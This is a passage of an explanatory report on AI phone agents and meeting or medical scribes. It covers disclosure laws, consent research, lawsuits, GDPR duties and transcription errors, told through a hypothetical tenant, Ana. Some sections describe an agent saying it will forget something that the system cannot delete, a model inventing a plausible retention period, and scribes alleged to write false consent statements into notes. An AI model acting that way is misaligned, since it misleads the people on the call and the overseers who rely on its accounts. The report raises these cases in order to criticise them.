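The United States has no general equivalent. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares the main state laws and the federal ban on deceptive practices as they stood in January. The last column of the table shows how they apply to Ana's call.

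| Law | When a business must disclose the AI | The repair firm's call to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | In trade or commerce with a consumer, if she might take the bot for a human | Probably covered |
| New Jersey | At the start of an interaction about selling or advertising merchandise or real estate | Probably not, since the firm isn't selling her anything |
| California | In a commercial transaction, if the business intends to mislead someone about the bot to bring about the deal | Only with that intent |
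| Utah | In a consumer transaction, if the consumer asks | Perhaps, if she asks |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | When the AI is unexpected and likely to affect a consumer's choice about a product | Doubtful, since the landlord chose the firm |

Maine's law is the broadest of these. Plaintiffs don't have to show that the bot misled or harmed anyone. The law took effect on 24 September 2025, and individuals have only a limited right to sue under it, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025).

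Telephone law adds some duties. The FCC, the federal communications regulator, has ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts robocalls. In 2024 it proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated calls (Federal Register, 2024). H.R. 1027, a bill introduced in Congress, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human (Congressional Research Service, *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*).

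California has a stricter rule for artificial voices on the phone. According to Mondaq, a human caller must first say that an artificial voice will follow, explain what the call is about and get the consent of the person called. If the rule covers an agent that books repairs, the firm would need a human to start every call, which would remove most of the reason for using the agent.

An agent that told Ana it was an AI, and nothing else about itself, would satisfy every law in the table, but she would still not know that a vendor was storing the call.

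### How Google's calls introduce themselves

Google has published sample openings for the calls it makes to check a business's details. In one, the voice says it is an automated service calling from Google Maps and that "this call is recorded to help improve Google services". The employee who answers learns within seconds who is calling, that the call is recorded, and a purpose for the recording, but can't tell whether "improve Google services" includes training a model. The samples date from the pandemic, and calls that Google places for customers may open differently.

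The customer who requests a call gets a fuller explanation than the business that receives it. According to Search Engine Journal, when Google extended the feature in July 2025, users had to confirm that Google could phone businesses and share their request, and Google told them how it would use their data. Businesses did not have the same chance to agree beforehand. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019) reported that Google had switched the calls on by default and that owners had to opt out.

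An employee can opt the business out during a call by saying something like "Please stop calling my business". Google warns that the business may still get occasional manual calls from Google staff, and calls that map a company's phone menu have a separate opt-out number. Google can easily honour the spoken request because it decides which numbers it dials. Deleting something the employee said would be harder, because the agent would have to reach every stored copy.

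### Staying on the line

After a notice, a person who keeps talking is usually taken to have consented. That is reasonable evidence of consent when someone phones a pizzeria, because she can hang up and order elsewhere. But Ana needs the repair and her landlord chose the firm, so staying on the line mainly shows that she wants the appointment. It would be stronger evidence of consent if the agent offered to book by text message or to have a human dispatcher call her, without a longer wait.

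The notice also comes before Ana knows what she will say. At the start, she expects to agree on a time, and recording that seems harmless. She mentions the pregnancy and her neighbour four or five minutes later, when the notice is no longer on her mind. Even informed consent at the start is a poor guide to what she would want by then, so she also needs a way to change the terms during the call.

Meeting hosts often ask, "Does anyone mind if I record?" and treat silence as consent. A junior employee who minds has to say so in front of the manager, and may have to explain why. A host who wants an honest answer could ask in the invitation, let people reply privately, and leave the notetaker off if anyone objects, without revealing who did.

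### Consent after a short and a full explanation

Doctors' offices provide the best evidence on consent because many doctors now use an *ambient scribe*, a tool that records the visit and drafts the medical notes. Patients have a reason to agree, since the doctor can look at them instead of a screen. They also depend on the person asking for their consent.

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at a large academic health centre in New York. The researchers observed and interviewed 18 clinicians, and surveyed 103 patients who said they had already encountered the AI documentation tool. After a brief explanation, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to its use. When the explanation added details about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed.

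The survey also found that 61 patients did not want the vendor to receive their data. Even if all 19 who refused after the brief explanation were among them, the other 42 agreed to the tool while objecting to a central part of how it works. Such consent is a weak basis for sharing the recording with a vendor.

The extra facts may not explain the whole 26-point drop. The same patients answered both questions, so the second explanation may have suggested that something was wrong. It was also longer, which may have had its own effect, and the results don't show which fact put people off. The patients were mostly young and well educated, and they were answering a survey on an app, which is easier to refuse than a doctor in the room.

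Very few patients refuse. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, covering more than 2.5 million uses, in which under 0.5% refused after a standard notice such as a sign or a spoken explanation. Most of those who didn't refuse may have been content, but some may have missed the sign and others may have found it awkward to object. One doctor in the New York study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A patient suggested that the front desk ask instead.

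Patients' willingness also depended on the topic. For a routine physical, 63.1% said the tool would not change their behaviour. But 35.0% said they would censor themselves when discussing mental health, 40.8% sexual health and 51.5% illegal activity. A single yes at the start of the visit therefore covers topics that many patients would want to decide on separately. Lawrence and colleagues recommend that clinics inform patients before the visit and ask again just before it begins. They also suggest letting patients accept the tool for some kinds of visit and refuse it for others.

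*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an interview and observation study, found that patients sometimes ask a doctor to switch the scribe off partway through a visit. It recommends treating consent as a continuing negotiation, with a pause control and a sign that shows whether the tool is recording. This approach would suit Ana's call well, but her agent would have to provide the pause control and the sign by voice.

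### Notes that say the patient agreed

Two California lawsuits allege that ambient scribes documented consent that patients had not given. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) reports the account of Jose Saucedo, who had an appointment at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in San Diego in July 2025. He says he learned that the visit had been recorded only when he read his medical notes. The notes said he had been told about the recording and had "consented", but he says neither was true. According to the complaint, Abridge, the app that recorded the visit, inserted such statements automatically.

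Saucedo says that when he contacted Sharp, the clinic apologised, confirmed that it had recorded him and said the recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. In his lawsuit, he estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. He wants damages, a correction to his records and an order that Sharp obtain proper consent before using the tool. Sharp declined to comment on the case.

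He relies on California's recording law and its medical confidentiality act, which he says requires a clinic to get written authorisation before sharing identifiable medical information with an outside company. According to Fisher Phillips, his lawyers argue that sending the audio outside the clinic is enough for liability, even if nobody at the vendor listens to it.

According to Farley and Saladrigas, *Stewart v. Kurien* makes the same allegation about false statements in the notes. TechTarget reports that a third case, filed in April 2026 against Sutter Health and MemorialCare over the same Abridge scribe, alleges that they recorded without first obtaining meaningful consent.

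If the allegations are true, the cause could simply be a template with a standard sentence about consent. A doctor who reads the draft for clinical mistakes might easily skip that line. The false sentence is worse than a missing one because it turns the medical record into evidence against the patient. The clinic could have prevented this by leaving the line blank until the doctor confirmed that they had asked for consent, or by having the software check the transcript for that question.

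The audio would show whether anyone asked Saucedo, but it may be deleted after a month, while the note remains. Even before then, patients may not be able to obtain it. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a Washington State case, the court found that patients have no right to ambient AI recordings, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The association and other medical groups had argued that these tools are aids for writing the record, like dictation or handwritten notes. That argument is sensible for a doctor's unfinished draft but less convincing in a dispute about consent, where the recording may be the only neutral evidence.

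### "Stop recording"

A voice agent can't continue a conversation without listening, but it may be able to stop saving the audio and transcript. If the vendor's system doesn't allow that, the agent can offer to end the call and have a person call back on a line that isn't recorded.

People can pause a notetaker without disrupting the meeting, but someone has to find the control. A pause may also leave some speech in the system. Zhu and Callison-Burch point out that an overhearing agent that waits for its user's signal might need a rolling buffer, a short store of recent audio, to understand what it missed. If the account holder restarts such a tool a few seconds after a private remark, the buffer could still contain the remark. A pause should therefore empty the buffer or stop filling it.

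American telephone law already gives informal requests legal force in one area, robocalls. Under a 2024 FCC rule, people can withdraw consent to these calls by "any reasonable method" that makes the wish clear, according to Kelley Drye. The FCC has postponed part of that rule, and its *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), published in September, sets out plans to revise the robocall rules. The right concerns future calls and texts, so it would help Ana stop the agent from phoning again but not remove what she had already said.

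### "Do not remember this"

When Ana asks the agent not to write something down, the model talking to her may understand her request but be unable to comply. If a separate model processes the transcript after the call, as on Retell's platform, it will receive both her remark and her request, and it may still follow the firm's standing instruction to note anything unusual.

For the request to work, the talking model has to mark the relevant passage during the call, and both the model that writes the summary and the software that fills in the customer record must leave it out. To remove the remark altogether, the vendor would also have to cut it from the transcript and the audio, and any supplier that kept a copy would have to delete it. If the vendor hasn't built these steps, the model's reply "of course, I'll forget that" is false, even if it sounds sincere.

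If the firm has tested that the agent can leave a remark out of the notes, the agent can say that it will. It can say that it has asked for a deletion once it has sent the request. The storage system's confirmation of a deletion may not cover backups or another company's copy.

### "What do you keep?"

Human staff often struggle with this question too. The clinicians Lawrence and colleagues interviewed were often unsure how the vendor stored data. One doctor learned only from the product team that it would keep the data for up to a year and study transcripts to improve the tool. Another medical centre surveyed its patients before introducing a scribe, and 1,893 of the 9,171 people it contacted responded. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* reports that the centre then briefed staff on security and retention so that they could answer patients' questions.

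An agent needs the same briefing, because a language model does not have a vendor's retention period unless someone supplies it, and it may make up a plausible one. In the agent's instructions, the deployer can give the vendor's name, what the vendor stores and for how long, whether it trains on calls, and whom to contact. If a fact is missing, the agent should say it doesn't have it. The firm also has to update these instructions when the vendor changes its policy, or the agent will keep describing the old one.

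### Whether the promise binds the firm

A Canadian case suggests that a business may be liable for what its agent tells people. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable after the chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The passenger had relied on the chatbot's answer when he bought his tickets and could show what it had cost him.

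Ana's position is weaker because she made her request after the remark, so the agent's "of course" did not lead her to reveal it. She has also lost no money. If she had first asked, "Can I tell you something off the record?" and the agent had said yes, she would have spoken because of the promise, and the firm would find it much harder to argue that the promise meant nothing. An agent should be especially careful when answering that question.

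The European Commission connects the duty of an agent to name its principal with accountability for what the agent does, but its guidelines don't settle whether an agent's spoken promise is enforceable. A firm could try to avoid the problem by announcing that nothing its agent says is binding, but that would be hard to reconcile with using the agent to make appointments that the firm expects Ana to keep.

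### How Ana's call could go

Suppose the repair firm, Acme Repairs, uses a vendor called VoiceCo that keeps recordings for 30 days and never trains on them. The agent could begin: "Hello, I'm an AI system calling for Acme Repairs about the repair your landlord ordered. VoiceCo, which runs this system, records the call, keeps the recording for 30 days and doesn't train AI on it. You can also book by text or with a person. Shall we go on?" This takes about 20 seconds to say and includes all five facts from the table.

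Ana says yes and agrees to Tuesday at four. She gives the door code, mentions her pregnancy and her neighbour's absence, and adds, "Please don't write that last part down." The agent answers, "I'll put only the time and the door code in the notes. The rest is still on the recording, and I can't delete that myself. Would you like me to ask the office to delete it?" Ana says yes, and asks what else they keep. The agent says, "They keep a transcript, also for 30 days. I'll text you the office's number and a reference for this call, so you can check what they did."

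The agent lists what it will write down, so it doesn't have to ask whether "the last part" included the pregnancy. Asking would have put the remark in the transcript a second time. The agent also offers to ask for a deletion without promising that the office will agree. If VoiceCo can't delete a recording early, the agent should tell Ana that the recording will stay for 30 days instead of offering to ask.

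## Who is responsible under the GDPR, and on what grounds data may be kept

American wiretap law mainly covers the moment of capture. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, also covers every copy that exists afterwards. Someone must be responsible for each copy and have a legal ground for keeping it. Suppose Ana and the repair firm are both in the EU.

### Why Ana needs no contract

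The GDPR protects any living person whom the information identifies or could identify. Ana doesn't have to be anyone's customer, and the firm's terms with the landlord or the vendor can't remove its duties to her. Britain kept almost the same rules when it left the EU, so advice from its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is useful in the EU too.

The law defines personal data broadly. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, published two posts on transcription in early 2026. According to Letslaw's *When voice becomes data*, a voice can identify someone directly or indirectly, so the GDPR applies from the moment of recording, and the metadata that a transcription service generates are personal data too. Inferences about a person also count as personal data. In January 2025 the ICO advised the maker of a notetaker for financial advisers, which also updates customer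 records, that anything the tool derives about a client is personal data, such as an appetite for risk or a possible financial vulnerability. The advice appears in DRCF's *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (2025), a case study from a forum of British regulators. So if a summary of Ana's call described her as "likely to complain", that would be her personal data, although she never said it and it may be wrong.

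The neighbour has the same protection if the record lets someone work out who is away, and a note next to Ana's address probably does. The door code is a harder case. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A code kept in Ana's customer record so that a repairer can reach her flat probably meets that test.

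### The firm, the vendor and the landlord

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The repair firm is the controller of Ana's call because it chose to phone tenants and decided what the agent should find out. The vendor is normally its processor. Their contract must require the vendor to follow the firm's documented instructions and to delete or return the data when the service ends. The vendor needs the firm's authorisation to send the conversation to a supplier of language models.

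An AI agent cannot be a controller or processor under the GDPR, because only people and organisations can be either. In a January 2026 report on agents, quoted by Lewis Silkin (2026), the ICO wrote that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". The ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they "develop, deploy or integrate", but it also lists working out who is the controller and who is the processor among the new difficulties agents create.

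The AEPD followed with guidance on agents in February. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls it the first guidance of such detail from a European data protection authority. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* reports that it connects GDPR duties to features such as planning and memory. According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), the AEPD treats an agent as a way of processing data, not as a technology to assess in isolation. A company that adds an agent usually changes how it processes data and has to review its compliance. For example, a repair firm that replaces its dispatcher with an agent can't rely on the privacy assessment it wrote for the dispatcher.

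A vendor's role can change from one use of the data to the next. In its advice on the notetaker, the ICO explained that no organisation is a controller or processor by nature, and that the vendor might be a processor, a joint controller or an independent controller depending on the processing. If the vendor transcribes Ana's call for the firm and later uses the transcript to improve its own speech recognition, it is a processor for the transcription but a controller for the improvement, because it chose that purpose itself. As a controller, it needs its own legal ground and must give Ana information directly.

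Under the GDPR, a vendor that could reuse calls but never does remains a processor, which is closer to California's extension test than to the capability test. Ana also does not have to allege what a company does inside its own systems, as Eliza Taylor had to, because the GDPR requires the controller to demonstrate compliance. She can complain free of charge to a data protection authority, which can investigate and impose a fine.

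The firm can't avoid responsibility by leaving reuse to the vendor. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had embedded Facebook's Like button, which sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they didn't click it. The Court held the shop jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting the data and passing them on, but not for what Facebook did with them later. A repair firm that accepts a cheaper plan in return for letting the vendor train on its calls is in a similar position, and Ana could hold either company to account for the handover. In their guidance on AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (DSK, 2024), the German authorities prefer closed systems, in which the deployer keeps control of what goes in and the provider doesn't train on it, so a firm that follows this advice avoids the problem.

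The landlord is a separate controller, responsible for giving the firm Ana's number and for whatever the job report contains. If the firm attaches the call summary to that report, it needs a legal ground for sending each fact in the summary.

### A private person's agent

The GDPR does not apply to what an individual does for purely personal or household reasons. Without this exemption, anyone with an address book would need a legal ground for keeping it. The Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly.

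Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, put up web pages about her colleagues that gave names, phone numbers and the news that one of them had injured her foot. In 2003 the EU Court of Justice held that the household exemption didn't cover her, because she had published the information to an indefinite number of people. František Ryneš fixed a camera under the roof of his house in the Czech Republic after someone repeatedly broke his windows. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. In 2014 the Court held that the exemption didn't cover him either, because the camera filmed beyond his own property. The Court added that his wish to protect his home and family could still count as a legitimate interest, so the filming could still be lawful without the exemption.

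A third case, about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, is closer to an agent that phones strangers. The preachers made notes about people they visited at home, including their beliefs and family circumstances. The Court decided in 2018 that this was not a household activity, because the preaching was directed outside the preachers' own homes, at people who hadn't asked for it. It also held that the religious community could be a joint controller with its preachers even if it never saw the notes.

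The exemption probably covers a user whose agent phones a restaurant to book a table and notes that Marco can do a table for four at eight. Such a note is much like a diary entry. The call goes to a stranger, as the preachers' visits did, but the preachers worked for an organised community and the user is making a private booking. The exemption probably wouldn't cover a user whose agent phones sixty estate agents and builds a file on how each employee answered, if the user shares the file with other flat-hunters. After *Lindqvist*, it certainly wouldn't cover a user who posts recordings of the calls online. Ana's landlord could not rely on it even as a private individual with one flat, because letting property is a business activity.

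The household exemption protects the user, not the vendor. The GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. If the vendor keeps a recording for its own purposes, it is a controller and has duties to the receptionist whose voice is on it. But if the vendor only stores the recording for the user, it is a processor for someone the GDPR doesn't bind, so the receptionist has no controller to make requests to.

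### Contract and consent

A controller needs one of six grounds for each use of personal data. Only contract, consent and legitimate interests could realistically apply to Ana's call.

The contract ground covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract to which the data subject is a party. The firm cannot use Ana's data on the basis of its contract with the landlord, because she is not a party to it. Nor can it rely on her lease, according to the 2019 guidelines of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The guidelines refer to a valid contract with the data subject. A lawyer might argue otherwise, since the repair performs the landlord's duties under the lease and the GDPR does not expressly require the controller to be a party to the contract. The lease is a better ground for the landlord, who has to give Ana's number to somebody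 to get the boiler or the tap repaired.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. Ana's staying on the line after a notice would hardly qualify, for the reasons given earlier. If she withdraws her consent, the firm generally has to stop using the data and delete them unless it has another legal ground. Consent is therefore a poor basis for keeping appointment details, since the firm can't send a repairer if it has had to delete the appointment time.

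Consent suits optional uses better, if the request is specific. In July 2026 Bavaria's state forestry company (BaySF) produced a one-page consent form for video meetings, *Einwilligungserklärung zur Teilnahme an Videokonferenzen mit Aufzeichnung und Transkription* (2026). It lists audio and possibly video, who spoke when, the transcript, and any summaries that Microsoft's Copilot makes from it. A participant who signs at least knows that the meeting will produce more than a recording. But employees may not be able to refuse an employer's form freely, and authorities are usually sceptical of consent in employment. Ana also cannot consent on her neighbour's behalf.

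### Legitimate interests

That leaves legitimate interests, a ground with a three-step test. The controller must pursue a lawful and specific interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the person concerned must not override it. The controller must apply the test to each purpose separately, and for the repair firm the result differs for each of three common purposes.

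**Arranging the visit.** The firm wants to carry out a repair that the landlord ordered and Ana presumably wants. For that it needs her name, her number, a time and a way into the building. She expects the firm to use these facts and would be annoyed if it lost them. The test is easy to pass here, but only for these facts. The vendor has to process the audio during the call for the agent to answer, but nobody needs to store it afterwards to book a visit. The pregnancy and the neighbour's absence fail at the second step unless they affect the job.

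**Quality review.** The firm also has a good reason to check what its agent tells people. An agent that invents a time or mishears an address harms tenants, and no employee is on the line to notice. But reviewing a sample of calls will usually reveal such mistakes, so the firm would struggle to show that it needs to keep every call. Transcripts without names may also be enough. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has long advised employers not to record staff calls permanently or systematically unless a law requires it. That advice is partly meant to protect employees from surveillance, which is no longer a concern when an agent replaces the employee. But the recording still captures the caller, who is now the only person on it. The CNIL's 2026 programme includes work on transcription and automated analysis in call centres and video meetings, according to Digital Watch's *French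 data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

At the third step, much depends on what Ana could expect. If the agent told her that the firm reviews some calls for quality, the firm has a reasonable case for keeping hers for a short time. Her request not to write down "the last part" weakens that case for the end of the call. In Germany the firm would also need her authorisation before recording any audio, because secretly recording her is a crime there and the firm's interest must be lawful.

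**Marketing.** Suppose the firm wants its agent to phone Ana again in spring and offer her an air conditioner. The Court confirmed in October 2024 that a purely commercial interest may count as a legitimate interest. The case concerned a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to a sports shop and a gambling company. But the Court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first, which made it doubtful that sharing their details without asking was necessary. The firm could ask Ana just as easily. The balance of interests is also against the firm, because she gave her number to a landlord and would not expect a sales call after reporting a leaking tap.

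A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, probably decides the matter anyway. It requires prior consent for marketing calls made by automated systems that work without human intervention. An AI agent that dials and talks on its own fits that description at least as well as the taped-message machines the drafters had in mind.

For all three purposes, the firm must tell Ana which interest it is pursuing when it collects the data. In *Mousse*, a January 2025 case about a French rail ticket website, the Court held that a company can't rely on a legitimate interest it did not disclose at that time. The website made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" so that it could address them properly in its messages. The Court thought a neutral greeting would be enough. An agent that stores Ana's pregnancy to ask about the baby next time would find it even harder to show that it needs to.

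### Her pregnancy

Health data have stricter rules. A controller needs one of the usual grounds and also an exception listed in Article 9, and legitimate interests are not on that list. Pregnancy counts as health data. The Court treated the foot injury mentioned on Lindqvist's web page as health data, and in 2022 it extended the stricter rules to information from which someone can infer a sensitive fact. A summary that reads "tenant asks for no paint fumes until after June" might therefore fall under the stricter rules, although it doesn't mention a pregnancy.

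Explicit consent is the only exception likely to help the firm. If the job involves solvents, the agent can ask, "May I tell the repairer that you're pregnant, so that he brings something without fumes?" A yes would cover that message to that repairer, but not an entry in the customer record that all staff can see. Biometric data used to identify a person are also on the sensitive list, so a notetaker that recognises speakers by their voiceprints would normally need explicit consent from each of them.

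Taken literally, the rule is impossible for the firm to follow, because the vendor's system is processing health data without an exception as soon as Ana mentions her pregnancy unprompted. The Court faced a similar problem in *GC and Others* (2019), a case about search engines, which can't screen the whole web for sensitive facts in advance. It held that the prohibition applies to a search engine within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In draft guidelines on web scraping, the automated collection of online data, the EDPB suggests that this reasoning may help a controller who collects sensitive data incidentally. According to Europrivacy, the controller must take measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data, and the EDPB stresses that there is no general exemption. The guidelines were open for comment until the end of October 2026.

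In Ana's case, this argument would excuse the firm for hearing the remark but not for keeping it in the notes. The firm can't stop tenants from mentioning their health, but it can instruct the model that writes the summary to leave such remarks out. The argument is weaker for the recording, since the firm chose to store it and Ana has pointed out which part she objects to.

### Purpose, quantity and time

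Even with a valid ground, a controller can't keep everything for as long as it likes. Under *purpose limitation*, the firm may reuse data only for a purpose compatible with the original one, unless Ana consents or a law provides for the reuse. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the setting in which the person gave the information, how sensitive it is, how the reuse could affect her, and what safeguards exist. These factors resemble contextual integrity, though the GDPR does not use the term. The firm could look up the agreed time to answer a complaint that nobody came, but it could not use a year of appointments to work out when tenants are usually at home.

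*Data minimisation* limits personal data to what is needed for the purpose. An agent can't control what people tell it, but its deployer decides which fields the customer record contains. Separate fields for the time and for access instructions will result in less irrelevant personal information being recorded than a large "notes" field. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants recommend filtering out background noise, so that the device doesn't process the voices of other people in the room.

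*Storage limitation* means that the firm may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. The law sets no fixed period, so the firm has to choose one and be able to justify it. Facts from the same call can have different retention periods.

| What Ana said | Until the repair is finished | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the visit | The firm may keep it under legitimate interests | It may stay with the invoice as proof of the job |
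| Door code | The same, if only the repairer can see it | Delete, unless the repairer has to come back |
| Pregnancy | Only with explicit consent, for instance to avoid fumes | Delete |
| Neighbour away | No ground, because the repair doesn't depend on it | No ground |

A firm can reasonably keep the whole recording as evidence if a dispute has begun or the call ended badly. For an ordinary booking, the entry "Tuesday at four, confirmed by tenant" will be enough to settle nearly any dispute, and it leaves out details such as the door code.

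### What the firm has to tell Ana and her neighbour

Article 13 applies when a controller collects data directly from a person. At that moment, the controller must tell her who it is and how to reach it, why and on what legal grounds it will use the data, who will receive them, how long it will keep them and what rights she has. Regulators accept layered notices, so an agent on the phone can state the most important facts and send her the rest or tell her where to find it.

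Article 14 covers personal data obtained from someone other than the person it is about, so it applies to both Ana and her neighbour. The firm got Ana's number from her landlord. When a controller uses such data to contact a person, it must inform her by the time of that first contact, including where it got the data. So the agent should explain how the firm got Ana's number, even if she could guess.

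In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 13 of the GDPR applied when ticket inspectors in Stockholm filmed passengers with body cameras. Because the footage came directly from the passengers, the transport company had to inform them at the time, whereas Article 14 can allow up to a month. The Court was concerned that a delay would permit hidden surveillance. The same reasoning should cover people in a meeting whom a silent notetaker records without asking them anything. Article 50(1) of the AI Act doesn't require anyone to announce the notetaker, but the GDPR does if the account holder is using it for work. The EDPB's guidelines on voice assistants likewise extend the duty to inform to people who speak to a device without an account and to those it records by accident.

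If the repair firm keeps a note that the neighbour is away, Article 14 gives it at most a month to tell the neighbour that it has the note, where it came from and why it keeps it. To do so, the firm would have to collect more data, including the neighbour's name. Article 14 makes an exception where informing someone would take disproportionate effort. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* explains that controllers who use this exception for web scraping must still publish a detailed privacy notice. A notice on the repair firm's website would satisfy the rule, but the neighbour has no reason to visit it. Deleting the note is easier than informing the neighbour or publishing a notice, so the duty may help the neighbour more by encouraging the firm to delete the note than by keeping the neighbour informed.

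### Which reforms have become law

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The two sets of changes have since proceeded separately, and those to the AI Act are now law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave them final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and they took effect in July, as the National Law Review reported. The AI Act changes do not alter the GDPR's grounds for keeping a phone call.

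The Digital Omnibus's proposed changes to the GDPR are not law. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, from ztfr.eu, explains that the Commission had proposed a new Article 88c confirming that companies can develop and operate AI systems on the ground of legitimate interests, as well as an exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the narrower definition and saw no need for a special ground for AI training, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

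The member states changed their minds about Article 88c. A draft rejected it in April, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the rejection as final. Six months later, the Council agreed on a position that contains a version of the article. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February.

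Sources disagree about how much the new article would change. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically count as lawful, even for people who were never a company's customers. In its view, the right to object mentioned in the text adds nothing to existing law. Rudl describes a smaller change, in which the legal ground would still be Article 6, with a right to object, although he calls that basis shaky. According to noyb, Germany supported the text, but Rudl reports that it voted against it.

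If noyb is right about the wording, the article would cover much more than training. An agent's entire phone call takes place "in the context of AI", so a firm might no longer have to weigh its interests against Ana's. She could still object if she knew whom to contact. If the article only confirms that AI companies may use the ordinary test, it changes little, because the CNIL already says that developers of AI systems will most commonly rely on legitimate interests, subject to conditions and safeguards.

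Another package, Omnibus IV, is further along. Most organisations must keep an internal list of what personal data they use and why, though small and medium-sized ones have some relief. The reform would extend that relief to companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, except for high-risk processing, according to the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*. Parliament adopted the package in November 2026, but the Council must still formally approve it, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The firm's duties to Ana would stay the same, but a firm without such a list may find it harder to tell her what it keeps.

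## Summaries and customer records

Even if the repair firm's vendor deletes the recording of Ana's call after 30 days, the firm may still have a record a year later that she was pregnant. Software will have turned the call into a transcript, the transcript into a summary and the summary into database entries. Each step leaves out some of what she said and can add things she didn't say.

### From a voice to a database entry

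Speech recognition software first turns the audio into words. Diarisation then identifies who said them. This is fairly easy on a call with an agent, because the vendor already has the agent's side as text and Ana's voice usually arrives on its own channel. It can be harder in a meeting room, where a notetaker may have only one audio stream and people interrupt each other.

A language model then receives the labelled transcript and an instruction, for example to summarise the call in three sentences. The same model or another fills in a form whose fields the deployer chose. Some fields hold facts the caller stated, such as a phone number or what needs repairing. Others require a judgement, such as how satisfied she sounded or how likely she is to buy something.

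Finally, the vendor's software sends the form to the deployer's CRM database. It typically searches for the caller's phone number and attaches the call to the matching customer record, or creates a new record if none matches. HubSpot, a widely used CRM system, has separate fields for a logged call's notes and for a web link to the recording. The audio can therefore stay on the vendor's server. When the vendor deletes it, the link stops working, but the notes remain in the deployer's database.

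Suppose Ana said: "Tuesday at four should be all right. I'm pregnant, so I'm mostly at home. My neighbour's away, so at least the drilling won't bother her. Oh, please don't write that last part down." If nobody has told the models to leave anything out, the result could look like this.

| Stage | Possible content | What is missing | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Six minutes with her voice | Nothing | Nothing |
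| Transcript | Her sentences, labelled "caller" | Her tone and pauses | Any misheard words |
| Summary | "Tenant confirmed Tuesday 4 pm. Pregnant, usually at home. Neighbour away." | Her doubt about the time; her request | "Confirmed" |
| Customer record | Her number, the time, the door code, the summary, "mood: anxious", "likelihood of buying: high" | Any reason for the last two entries | The mood and the likelihood |

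The last entry is strange but plausible, since a model told to find sales opportunities could treat a coming baby as a reason to offer an air conditioner. The worst omission is Ana's request, because an employee who opens the record learns that the neighbour is away but not that Ana asked the firm to leave that out.

### Errors in the transcript

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number spoken. The best systems now average about 4.4% on standard tests, compared with 20–30% in 2005, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). On spontaneous speech their rate is 5–12%. If Ana speaks 450 words during her call, the transcript will contain roughly 22 to 54 errors. Most will be harmless, but if one digit of the door code is wrong, the repairer won't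 be able to get in.

Much of what ends up in a customer record comes from very short answers, which are the hardest to transcribe. In *CARB* (2026), a test of speech recognition, error rates for single-word responses were between 34% and 68%, probably because the models had few neighbouring words to go by. Giving the models context reduced errors, but it also made them more likely to write the expected answer when the speaker had said something else. For example, when a tenant gives a new door code, the model may write the one on file.

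Transcription software often leaves out hesitations too. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (2026) reports that software correctly transcribed only 30–56% of word-level disfluencies, such as repeated parts of words. A reader may not notice the omission, but "I sup– I suppose Tuesday" is a weaker yes than "I suppose Tuesday".

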